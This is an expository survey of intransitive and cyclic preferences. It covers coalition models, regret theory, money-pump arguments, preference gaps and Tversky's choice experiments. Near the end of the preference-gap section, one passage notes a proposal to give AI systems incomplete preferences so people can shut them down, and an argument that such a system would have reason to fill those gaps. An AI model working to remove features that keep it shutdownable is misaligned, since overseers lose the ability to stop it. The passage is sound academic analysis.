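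Coherence requires every two coalitions to share at least one criterion, which prevents contradictions within a pair but not cycles. If every criterion in one coalition ranks x strictly above y, then every other coalition contains at least one of those criteria, so no coalition can support y over x. In the cycle above, {1, 3} supports A over B, {1, 2} supports B over C, and {2, 3} supports C over A. Every two of these coalitions share a criterion, so they satisfy coherence. No criterion could belong to all three, because it would have to rank A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can do.

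Aguiar, Hjertstrand, Serrano and Evren prove in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* that a finite record of purchases satisfies WARP exactly when it fits some coherent coalition model in which every utility function rises with the quantity of each good. Their version of WARP compares purchases in pairs and allows indifference. Two purchases violate it only if each reveals a preference for its own basket over the other and at least one of these preferences is strict.

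The shopper who bought baskets X, Y and Z shows how their construction works. Her purchases in weeks 1 and 2 do not conflict, so by Afriat's theorem some utility function makes both best choices. It must rank X above Y, because she bought X when Y was cheaper, and Y above Z, because she bought Y when Z was cheaper. A function for weeks 2 and 3 must rank the baskets Y, Z, X, and one for weeks 1 and 3 must rank them Z, X, Y. These three rankings are the criteria from the start of this section, with different letters.

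Each week's coalition then consists of the two functions that cover that week. Both functions in the week 1 coalition rank X as the best basket she could afford that week, so the coalition supports her purchase. The same is true of the other weeks. Any two coalitions share the function that covers both their weeks, so the coalitions are coherent. Longer records work the same way, with one function for each pair of purchases and one coalition for each purchase.

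The theorem shows that an agent of this kind could have produced the record, but not that the shopper is one. The construction uses 1,225 utility functions for 50 purchases, and no shopper consults that many. A model with three recognisable criteria, such as size, view and commute, is a much better explanation when it fits the record.

An agent with several criteria is not necessarily consistent in pairs. If any single criterion is a coalition of its own, and so enough to justify a choice, two criteria that disagree can justify x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* shows that, under standard assumptions about the utility functions, such an agent either satisfies GARP or makes some pairs of purchases that directly contradict each other.

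Stricter voting rules allow only longer cycles. Suppose an agent judges four options by four criteria and prefers one option to another only when at least three criteria agree. From best to worst, the criteria rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Three criteria favour A over B, three favour B over C, three favour C over D, and three favour D over A. But the criteria split two against two over A and C, and over B and D, so the agent has no preference within those pairs. These preferences form the same ring of four as in the earlier sections, with the same missing comparisons, and they pass every check on triples.

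In general, if any k coalitions share a member, the agent's purchases will contain no contradictory cycle of k or fewer purchases. Conversely, any record without such cycles fits a model with such coalitions.

An agent with hidden cycles may find that some budgets have no best option. Suppose a shopper has $22 to spend on each of three occasions. Three goods cost $4, $1 and $5 on the first occasion, $5, $4 and $1 on the second, and $1, $5 and $4 on the third. Each time she buys four units of one good and one unit of each of the others. She buys four of the first good on the first occasion, four of the second on the second, and four of the third on the third. Her purchases form a cycle, but no two of them contradict each other. Now suppose she has $22 again and every good costs $3.33, so each of her old baskets would cost about $20. Whatever she buys with the full $22, its cost at the three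 old sets of prices averages $22, so on at least one earlier occasion she could have afforded it but chose an old basket instead. She now rejects that old basket even though it costs less, which contradicts her earlier choice. An experimenter who controls prices could use a budget like this to expose the cycle.

### Regret

A person who buys shares may care how much better other shares would have done. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and independently David Bell, built regret theory on this idea in 1982. In this theory, the value of an outcome depends partly on what the rejected option would have paid, and large differences between the two payoffs have a disproportionately large effect.

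Suppose three states of the world are equally likely, and three options pay as follows.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

To compare two options, the agent takes the difference between them in each state, squares it, keeps its sign, and adds up the results. For A against B, the differences are −1, −1 and 2, which become −1, −1 and 4. The total is 2, so the agent prefers A. For B against C the differences are −1, 2 and −1, and for C against A they are 2, −1 and −1. Both totals are also 2, so the agent prefers B to C and C to A.

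Each option pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so an agent who looked only at the odds would be indifferent between all three, as would one who added up the differences without squaring them. An agent who counted the states in which each option did better would have the opposite cycle, because B pays more than A in two of the three states. Squaring favors A because it gives A's one large advantage more weight than B's two small ones.

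Indifference cannot explain the regret cycle. If A paid 0.2 less in every state, its total against B would be 1.8² − 2 × 1.2², or 0.36, and the agent would still prefer A to B.

In general, let Φ(x,y) be the net advantage of receiving x when the refused option would have paid y. For any payments x > y > z, regret theory assumes that

Φ(x,z) > Φ(x,y) + Φ(y,z).

In the example, payments of 3, 2 and 1 give 4 > 1 + 1. If the two sides of this inequality were always equal, every advantage would be a difference between two scores, as in the triangle test for strengths of preference. The agent would then follow expected utility theory, which ranks options by the probability-weighted average score of their outcomes and so rules out cycles.

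Loomes and Sugden argued that regret cycles can be rational. If people feel regret, they can reasonably take it into account when they choose, and how much they feel depends on what they turned down. Choosing A over B exposes them to different regrets than choosing A over C, so preferring A to B and B to C does not commit them to preferring A to C. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, describe people in regret theory as acting on "consistent, but nontransitive, preferences". These people are consistent in that they use the same formula for every comparison.

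Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, prove that preferences based on regret must be intransitive unless the agent follows expected utility theory.

A theory of pairwise comparisons also leaves open what the agent does when all three options are available at once. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extend regret theory to larger sets of options. They show that an agent with cyclic pairwise preferences does not cycle endlessly under the extended theory.

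### Different rankings for different menus

In the coalition model, several rankings can influence the same choice. An agent might instead follow one ranking at a time and switch between rankings when the menu changes. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) measure inconsistency by the smallest number of rankings needed to explain what an agent would choose from every possible menu. Each choice must be the best option on its menu according to at least one of the rankings. A fully consistent agent needs only one ranking.

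The diner who switches from fish to steak when frog's legs are on the menu needs two rankings. Someone who acts as morally as possible unless that requires too much personal sacrifice, and then acts selfishly, typically needs two as well. A recruiting officer who picks the best candidate from whichever field has the most applicants needs one ranking for each field, provided every field has at least two possible candidates.

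For N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. Let b be an option that the agent does not choose from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the agent chooses an option other than b, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the agent chooses b, some other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking that puts the missing option first explains the choice, because b comes next.

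As the number of options, N, grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings to explain them. Since 19 rankings can explain any choices among 20 options, an explanation that uses all 19 is nearly uninformative. An explanation that uses only a few rankings is more informative, because few patterns of choice can be explained that way.

However, the number of rankings does not measure how simple the agent's rule is. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs log₂ N rankings, rounded up, or four for 16 slices. A voter who always chooses the median candidate on a left-right scale needs more than N − 6√N rankings, which is close to the maximum when N is large. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this voter might be better explained as trying to balance two opposed rankings in every choice. The coalition model is closer to this idea because it lets several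 rankings affect one choice.

The measure also needs choices from menus of three or more options. Two rankings can explain any set of choices between pairs, because each choice agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse. An agent with one small cycle and an agent who tossed a coin for every pair would typically both need two. For choices between pairs, the number of cyclic triples is a better measure.

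### Redescribing the options

The diner's two rankings become one if we list "steak where the kitchen serves frog's legs" as a separate dish. John Broome considers whether the same approach could remove every cycle. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down a climb to stay at home would be cowardly.

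Maurice's preferences among three options form a cycle. If we split staying at home into "home after refusing Rome" and "home after refusing the mountains", his preferences fit a single ranking, from most to least preferred: home after refusing Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after refusing the mountains.

Unlimited splitting removes every cycle because transitivity applies only when two preferences share an option, and after the splitting none do. In a cycle of three, for example, if we include in each option's description the alternative it is compared with, the three options become six, and each appears in only one preference.

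Broome's rule is to treat two outcomes as different options only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's two ways of staying at home are different options, and his preferences are consistent, if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to care which trip he refused. Otherwise they are the same option, and his preferences form a cycle. His choices cannot show which is true, because no one can offer him a choice between staying at home after refusing Rome and staying at home after refusing the mountains.

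The rule raises a problem for moderate Humeanism, the view, named after David Hume, that rationality requires preferences to be consistent with one another but never rules out a single preference by itself. Broome argues that this view cannot work, because we must decide which preferences are reasonable before we can say whether any set of them is consistent. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that decision theory takes for granted a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and so cannot judge whether the description is legitimate. This may rescue the Humean view, but it does not help an observer who has only a record of choices and must supply the description herself.

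Broome's rule can remove the cycle that comes from regret, but not the one that comes from majority rule. Receiving 1 when the refused option would have paid 3 may feel worse than receiving 1 when it would have paid 2. If it is rational to care about this difference, the regretful agent faces different options in each comparison, and the cycle disappears. The apartment hunter's options are harder to redescribe this way. Apartment B has the same size, view and commute whether she turned down A or C, and nothing in the example suggests she cares which one she refused. Her cycle comes from how she combines the criteria, so it remains.

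### States and histories

A similar dispute concerns time. Many philosophers take preferences to be about whole histories of the world, including the past and the future. On this view, a tenant who pays to move from apartment A to B to C and back to A may like the round trip, as the stamp collector might. But if her preferences are about where she lives at a given moment, the moves suggest that those preferences are cyclic.

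Preferences about complete histories can be cyclic. Critics of the whole-history view say it makes the theory useless, because nobody ever chooses between two complete histories and, since each history happens only once, any behaviour fits some ranking of them. But suppose we ask the tenant only where she wants to live next year, and hold everything else in her life fixed. If she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, she has a cycle among three histories that differ only in next year's apartment.

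To find such a cycle, an observer should therefore offer options with a fixed date, such as leases that all start on the same day. The observer must also assume that the tenant's preferences do not depend on how the tenant got the lease. That assumption seems safe for most leases.

### Whether we could recognise such an agent

Donald Davidson raised a more basic doubt in the 1970s. He argued that we can attribute a preference to someone only as part of a larger pattern of beliefs and desires that makes sense of what the person does. He compared preference with length. If someone measured three rods and found the first longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first, we would suspect the measurements before concluding that lengths can be cyclic. Likewise, when a person seems to have cyclic preferences, we should suspect that we have misunderstood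 them or that they changed their mind.

Davidson's argument rules out an agent whose preferences are chaotic throughout, but it allows cycles within an otherwise orderly pattern. The apartment hunter ranks apartments consistently on each of her three criteria. She takes an apartment that is better than another on all three, and still takes it if it is improved further. An interpreter who knows this has plenty of evidence about what she wants and can predict her cycle from it.

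Edward describes another case in which we can predict the cycle, taken from Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit. A princess must choose between two of three princes, and decides to pick whichever would be more likely to win a boxing match. Prince A has beaten B in all ten of their fights, B has beaten C in all ten of theirs, and C has beaten A in all ten of theirs. Her preferences are cyclic because the boxing results are cyclic. We can understand her choices, since she applies one rule to the facts. The comparison with length fails here because "would beat in a fight", unlike "is longer than", need not be transitive.

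Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, reacted differently, reporting that he felt the same discomfort when he discovered cycles in his own preferences as when he found contradictions in his beliefs. If most people feel this way, they may revise their preferences once someone points out a cycle, and the cycle would then show only what they preferred before they thought about it. But the discomfort does not prove that the earlier preferences were unreal, just as correcting a belief does not prove that nobody held it.

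Counting orderly triples is a poor way to decide whether someone's choices have enough of a pattern to interpret, because most triples are orderly even when an agent chooses by tossing coins. The apartment hunter and the princess differ from the coin tosser because they would give the same answers if asked again, and because an observer who had learned their rules from other choices could predict those answers.

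## The money pump: what a chain of accepted trades proves

An observer can learn more from trades than from free choices, because someone who pays for a swap is unlikely to be indifferent. The money pump extends this idea to a chain of trades. Philosophers use it to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. An observer might instead use it to find out whether an agent has such preferences, which requires different premises.

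### The dean and the three contracts

The money pump first appeared in print in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), in a story about an academic and three posts. He prefers a contract for a full professorship (A) to one for an associate professorship (B), B to one for an assistant professorship (C), and C to A. In Gustafsson's version, he starts with contract A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange.

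| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Why he accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1,000 more salary | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | A better title for $500 less | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | A better title for $500 less | $60 |

He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

The argument has three premises:

- The academic will pay something for each swap he prefers.
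- He judges each trade as if it were the only one.
- His preferences stay the same throughout.

We can conclude that he is irrational only if we add that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. He must pay knowingly because a dealer with better information can take money from anyone. The academic must therefore know the whole series of offers in advance, but this makes it harder to defend the premise that he judges trades one at a time.

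### An agent that looks ahead

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who knows the whole series of trades in advance can refuse to trade. The academic can work out where to stop by reasoning backwards. If he ever holds B, he will pay to get A back. Trading C for B would therefore leave him with A and $60 less than he started with, and he would rather keep C. So he pays $20 for C, refuses the next trade, and ends up with a contract he prefers to his original one.

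Wlodek Rabinowicz replied with a more persistent dean, who makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer the academic refuses. The academic will accept the last offer whatever he holds. If he accepts the first offer and gets C, he can then trade for B and finish with A, or keep C and finish with B. He prefers A to B, so he trades. If he refuses the first offer, similar reasoning shows that he will finish with B. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A, and refusing it leads to B. He prefers A even though it costs an extra $20, so he makes all three trades and loses $60.

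Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* identifies a weakness in this reply. The academic must assume that he would still choose rationally after making the mistake of refusing the first offer, but someone who has just made one mistake may reasonably expect to make another.

Dougherty's own pump needs no predictions. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her strawberry in exchange for her vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. The table shows how many pints of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate she ends up with, in that order, depending on whether she takes the first deal.

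| Her other two decisions | Takes the first deal | Refuses the first deal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1, 1, 1, less the fee | 2, 0, 1 |
| Accepts only chocolate for strawberry | 0, 1, 2, less the fee | 1, 0, 2 |
| Accepts only vanilla for chocolate | 1, 2, 0, less the fee | 2, 1, 0 |
| Refuses both | 0, 2, 1, less the fee | 1, 1, 1 |

In every row, taking the deal swaps a pint of vanilla and the fee for a pint of strawberry, and she prefers the strawberry. The same reasoning applies to the other two deals, so she accepts all three and finishes with the ice cream she started with and less money. The pump works only if her preferences between flavours do not depend on how much ice cream she already has, and if accepting one deal does not affect whether she accepts the others, as Dougherty acknowledges. It would not work on an academic who can hold only one post.

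Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed a pump that does work on him. The dean announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. If he refuses, swap A for B without a fee.
3. If he refuses again, swap A for C without a fee.

The academic would accept the third offer, because he prefers C to A. So at the second offer he is choosing between B now and C later, and he would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus $20. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

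This version avoids the weakness in Rabinowicz's. If the academic could reach the third offer without making a mistake, he would have known at the second that C was coming, and refusing B would have been a mistake after all. The same reasoning then shows that refusing the first offer is a mistake. He never has to trust himself after an irrational choice. Gustafsson also shows that a longer series can extract more than $1 million, provided small changes in the academic's wealth do not affect his preferences.

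The academic could still avoid being pumped by resolving to refuse every offer and keeping to that plan. At the third offer, he would have to turn down C even though he prefers it to A. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that only the options still open should guide a choice. Defenders of resolute planning reject that assumption, and the disagreement over whether a past plan can be a reason to act against a present preference remains the main obstacle to the argument.

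### Tiny payments and changes of mind

The premise that the academic will pay something for each swap also needs support, because his preference could be too weak for him to pay even the smallest coin. Gustafsson suggests replacing the payment with a small chance of having to pay. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* replies that arbitrarily small chances may not exist either, since a physical device has to generate them. An agent could then have cyclic preferences too weak for any real charge to exploit, though it would still trade around the cycle for free as often as anyone let it.

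An observer could recognise such an agent by offering free swaps between A and C in both directions. The agent would always give up A for C and never C for A, while an indifferent agent would have no reason to favour one direction.

Davidson and colleagues note that choices happen at different times, so each might come from a consistent ranking that lasts only a moment. To address this problem, they propose treating a preference as a lasting disposition and choices as evidence for it. If they learned that the academic had changed his mind about A and C partway through, they would reconsider their verdict.

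Some critics say the academic could escape the money pump by revising his preferences when he sees the trap. Gustafsson replies that if the academic has to give up his cyclic preferences to avoid the loss, the argument against them has succeeded. A change of mind is a problem, though, when the money pump is used to infer preferences from trades. If the academic's preferences changed during the trades, an observer who saw a completed loop would be wrong to infer that they were cyclic.

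### When two of the options tie

Suppose the academic prefers A to B and B to C but ranks A and C equally. His preferences are still intransitive, though he has no reason to pay to swap A for C. In 2010, Gustafsson showed how to turn such preferences into a strict cycle using three lottery tickets. Each ticket awards one of the contracts, depending on which one of three events happens.

| Ticket | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
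|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Ticket 1 gives the academic a better contract than ticket 2 in events 1 and 2, and an equally good one in event 3. If he prefers a ticket that is sometimes better and never worse, he prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2. For the same reason, he prefers ticket 2 to ticket 3 and ticket 3 to ticket 1, so the dean can now sell him tickets.

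Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the method but argues that it does not work on everyone, because the dean cannot control what the academic believes. If the academic is certain that event 1 will happen, the tickets are worth no more to him than contracts A, B and C, and the tie returns. Mongin concentrates on a more fragile pattern, in which A ties with B and B ties with C but the agent prefers A to C, like a coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra lump of sugar but can taste two. In this pattern, each strict preference between tickets depends on a single event, so the cycle breaks if the agent dismisses just one event.

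The events may also change what the person wants. Mongin imagines a climber who is choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso but does not know how fit he will be next year. If he is very fit, all three will bore him equally, and if he is unfit, all three will be equally dreadful. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is moderately fit, and even then he will not care about the smaller differences in height. Tickets that depend on his fitness therefore give him just one strict preference, which cannot form a cycle. Mongin argues that a roulette wheel would not solve the problem, because the climber's fitness stays uncertain whichever colour comes up.

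A simpler repair for the academic's case uses an assumption from Gustafsson's 2022 book that making one of two tied options slightly worse breaks the tie. If A comes with a one-cent charge, its tie with C breaks, and the academic prefers C to A minus a cent. He should still prefer A minus a cent to B, and B to C, so he has a strict cycle without any lotteries.

### One choice from all three contracts

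The trades may distract from the real fault. In 2013, Gustafsson imagined offering the academic all three contracts at once. There is then no series of trades for him to foresee, but whichever contract he takes, he prefers another. Davidson and colleagues had already argued that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other, and that cyclic preferences make such a choice impossible. They told the story of the trades to illustrate this, and ended it before the third payment.

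Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that preferences within pairs do not determine what someone prefers among three options. Broome's Maurice has cyclic preferences among home, Rome and the mountains, but can happily choose Rome from all three, because nobody will think him a coward for going there. Levy thinks that even someone whose cycle has no such excuse can happily choose from all three. A person may prefer C to A when those are the only options, but not when B is also available. Levy concludes that neither a series of trades nor a single choice shows what is wrong with cyclic preferences.

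Levy's escape makes the academic's preference between C and A depend on whether B is available, even if B tells him nothing new about either post. Anyone who considers this dependence a fault will still think his preferences are flawed. The pump that begins by charging him to keep A also relies less on choices among three options, because once he has predicted his later decisions, he has only two outcomes to compare at each offer.

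### What a completed loop reveals

The argument about rationality requires only a possible situation in which a cyclic agent would lose money. Gustafsson holds that rationality cannot depend on the luck of never meeting such a dean. An observer trying to learn the agent's preferences needs actual trades, whether or not the agent is rational. A shortsighted agent's preferences are easier to infer, because its trades show which option it prefers in each pair.

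The repair makes the pump a stronger argument about rationality but a worse test for inconsistent preferences. When the academic pays $20 to keep A, the record contains one payment and no loop, which doesn't rule out that he paid just to get rid of the dean.

Three accepted trades around a loop, each with a fee, are much better evidence, but a single mistake can produce them. Suppose an agent consistently ranks A above B and B above C, and decides wrongly on one offer in ten. It completes the dean's loop if it mistakenly accepts C in exchange for A and then correctly accepts the other two trades, which are improvements. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of completing four loops in a row is about one in 23,000. Repetition therefore helps to rule out error, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the agent likes making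 the round trip.

An agent may also accept a trade because it makes a later one possible. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives the example of people who do not want a mushroom pizza but would take one if many vegetarians nearby were offering sausage pizza in exchange. An observer can prevent this by carrying out only one of the accepted trades, picked at random, so that no trade can lead to another.

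A refused trade is weaker evidence of someone's preferences than an accepted one. The academic who foresees the standard pump refuses to swap C for B although he prefers B. An observer sees only that he paid for C and then kept it, which fits a consistent ranking with C at the top. People also refuse trades because they are indifferent, find the fee too high, distrust the dealer or have decided in advance not to trade. An agent that resists a money pump, including a person in an experiment, may therefore still have cyclic preferences.

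### Testing for a gap

An agent that refuses to swap A for B may also refuse to swap B for A. It could be indifferent and see no point in trading, or it could have an incomplete preference, which philosophers also call a gap. As with the stamps, adding a small bonus separates the two. Suppose an agent responds to the three offers of this small-improvement test as follows:

1. It has a pepperoni pizza and refuses a mushroom pizza.
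2. It has a mushroom pizza and refuses a pepperoni pizza plus $1.
3. It has a pepperoni pizza and accepts an identical one plus $1.

If every refusal meant that the agent ranked its own pizza at least as high as the offer, then pepperoni would be at least as good as mushroom, and mushroom at least as good as pepperoni plus $1. By transitivity, pepperoni would be at least as good as pepperoni plus $1, but the third response contradicts this. So no complete and transitive ranking explains the agent's answers. Indifference between the pizzas doesn't explain them, because an indifferent agent would have taken the dollar in the second offer.

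The third offer also tests whether the agent just dislikes the effort of trading. If it minded that effort as much as losing $5, it would have refused this offer too. It is still possible that the agent values a pizza more once it owns it, so that its ranking changes with what it has.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can be wide or narrow. An agent that refuses to trade one option for another plus a dollar may accept the trade for $50. If even the smallest change to an option would make the agent prefer one over the other, Gustafsson treats the gap as indifference.

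One commenter on *Why Subagents?*, a post by John Wentworth, asks what an agent with a preference gap between mushroom and pepperoni pizza would do if it had neither and had to pick one. Wentworth answers that its preferences leave this open. It might pick pepperoni and later, when it has mushroom, refuse to swap it for pepperoni. An observer who took both choices as strict preferences would think they contradicted each other, but the gap allows both.

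An agent can also complete a loop because of a gap in its preferences, meaning a pair of options it cannot rank. Suppose it accepts any trade that it does not consider a change for the worse. It swaps pepperoni for mushroom, then pays $1 to swap back, because it cannot rank mushroom against pepperoni either with or without the $1 loss. It now has its original pizza and a dollar less, but its preferences contain no cycle. If it decides such cases arbitrarily, repeated offers will distinguish it from an agent with a strict cycle, because it will sometimes stop halfway or trade in the other direction. An agent with a strict cycle that judges each trade separately will keep trading in the same direction.

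### Whether gaps cost the agent anything

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth describes an agent that avoids this loss by keeping what it has unless it prefers the alternative. He compares it to a committee in which every member has a veto. If one member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms, the committee will not swap either pizza for the other, but both members will accept a pizza with both toppings. Because every trade the committee accepts leaves each member at least as well off, no series of trades can bring it back to its original pizza with less money, provided that the members care about money. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

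Gustafsson argues that gaps are still exploitable. Suppose an agent has A, cannot compare it with B, and still could not compare them if either cost a few dollars more. A dealer announces four offers, and accepting one ends the series: pay $1 and keep A, pay $2 and keep A, swap A for B, and swap A for B less $1. The agent might accept or refuse the last offer. A cautious agent would therefore take B at the third offer, to avoid the risk of ending up with B less $1. At the second offer, it might pay $2 or wait for B, because it cannot compare A less $2 with B. It therefore pays $1 at the first offer, since this removes the risk of paying $2 and waiting would not lead to anything it prefers to A less $1.

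Wentworth's agent would avoid the money pump, because it knows that it would keep A at every offer. Gustafsson's reply again depends on the assumption that only the options still open should guide a choice. On that view, the agent's habit of keeping what it has cannot make taking B less $1 at the last offer irrational, so the agent should not rely on the habit. This argument is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences, because the agent can follow its rule without ever choosing an option it likes less.

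Wentworth later changed his mind for a different reason. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) defines a strategy as dominated if it is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The agent is exploited only if someone else gains from its loss. An agent that always keeps what it has can avoid exploitation and still miss improvements. If it has A and a dealer offers B for A, and then A plus $1 for B, it refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar.

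*Why Not Subagents?* develops this point with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose there is a one in four chance that they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and otherwise they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With their vetoes, John's average utility is 1.25 and David's is 2.5. If both gave up their vetoes, David's average would fall to 2.25, so he would not agree.

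But they can agree that John will give up his veto, and that David will give up his with a probability of one in three. They will then have anchovy three times in four, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. John's average rises to 1.5 and David's to 2.75. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps have an incentive to commit to a more complete ranking.

Wentworth and Lorell list several conditions for their argument. John and David must expect the same offers, since otherwise they may not agree on the probabilities. They must also plan ahead when they sign the contract, even though they ignore the future when they trade. The argument applies only to agents that can bind themselves in advance or whose designer does it for them. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that people can shut them down. If Wentworth and Lorell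 are right, such a system would have a reason to fill in the gaps in its preferences that the proposal relies on.

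## Experiments with repeated choices between pairs

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether people have cyclic preferences, usually by offering them gambles two at a time. Participants often choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. But people also answer the same question differently on different occasions, and researchers still disagree about how often such choices reflect cyclic preferences.

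### Tversky's five gambles

Early experiments found no reliable cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, argued that researchers were unlikely to find any without a theory of which options to offer. He designed five gambles around a simple rule he thought some people follow.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
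| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Participants could therefore compare prizes exactly, but had to judge the chances by eye.

Under this rule, which Tversky called a lexicographic semiorder, a person takes the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise takes the one with the larger prize. An employer might similarly hire the more intelligent of two applicants unless their test scores are within three points of each other, in which case the employer would hire the more experienced one.

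Suppose someone's threshold is 2/24. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24, so the person chooses by prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But a and e differ by 4/24, so the person prefers e to a, which completes a cycle. Because the person has a preference between every pair, there must also be cycles of three, such as a over c, c over e, and e over a. The Kendall and Smith formula gives five cyclic triples out of ten, the most that five options allow.

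Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight who seemed to follow the rule, meaning that they preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and preferred e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose four times within each of the ten pairs at every session, which gave 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, each participant played the gamble they had chosen on one randomly selected trial.

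One participant chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but also chose e over a 17 times. For six of the eight participants, the majority choices contained a cycle, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. Chance was an unlikely explanation for five of these six, according to his statistical test. Another participant said afterwards that he took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but was not sure.

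Tversky selected these participants, so the results do not show how common such cycles are. He also ran a single session with 36 unscreened students, and 13 met the selection criterion. Only six met it when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight when he used smaller prizes that were 10 cents apart. The pattern therefore depends on how far apart the options are.

In another experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky estimated a threshold from each student's earlier choices, then designed new applicants based on it. In the new choices, 30.7% of triples were intransitive. His rule predicted 30.2%, and the best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%.

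### Comparing options attribute by attribute

Tversky's rule is an extreme case of a broader model, in which a person compares two options one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages. Let uᵢ(x) be the value of option x on attribute i, and let φᵢ convert a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. The person finds x at least as good as y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … ≥ 0.

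If every φᵢ multiplies the difference by a constant, the sum equals the difference between two total scores, so no cycle is possible. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only case that guarantees transitivity. With two attributes, φ₁ and φ₂ may be curved, but they must have the same shape apart from a change of units. His rule breaks this condition because it treats small differences in the chance of winning as zero but counts every difference in prize. Regret theory, which compares payoffs state by state, produces cycles in a similar way.

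He thought people would be more likely to compare attributes directly when the presentation encouraged it. For example, voters who hear each candidate speak separately can form an overall opinion of each one. If the candidates debate one issue at a time, voters are more likely to compare them issue by issue.

### Why a single cycle proves little

A single mistake can produce a cycle, as with the dean's trades. If someone has a consistent ranking of three options but chooses wrongly one time in ten, their choices will form a cycle about 9% of the time when they are asked about each pair once.

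Repeating each question reduces this problem. If mistakes are independent, the chance that this person makes a mistake in more than half of 20 choices between the same two options is less than one in a million. Tversky therefore counted x as preferred to y if the participant chose x more than half the time. Let P(x,y) be the probability that someone chooses x over y. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 1/2, then P(x,z) is also at least 1/2.

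Someone with a fixed ranking satisfies this condition if they pick the higher-ranked option in each pair more than half the time, but someone whose ranking changes may violate it.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who lets his adviser choose where they meet. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, but at each meeting she ranks the places consistently, by how close they are to where she has just taught.

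| Day | Closest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

These are the same three rankings that produced a cycle when one agent combined them by majority rule. The adviser follows only one of them each day, so her preferences are transitive at every meeting. The cycle appears only when the student pools choices from different days.

### The triangle inequality

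The adviser's choices suggest a different test. No ranking can put x above y, y above z and z above x, so any ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences. If a person follows some ranking at every choice, however often it changes, the average over those rankings cannot exceed two either. Therefore

P(x,y) + P(y,z) + P(z,x) ≤ 2.

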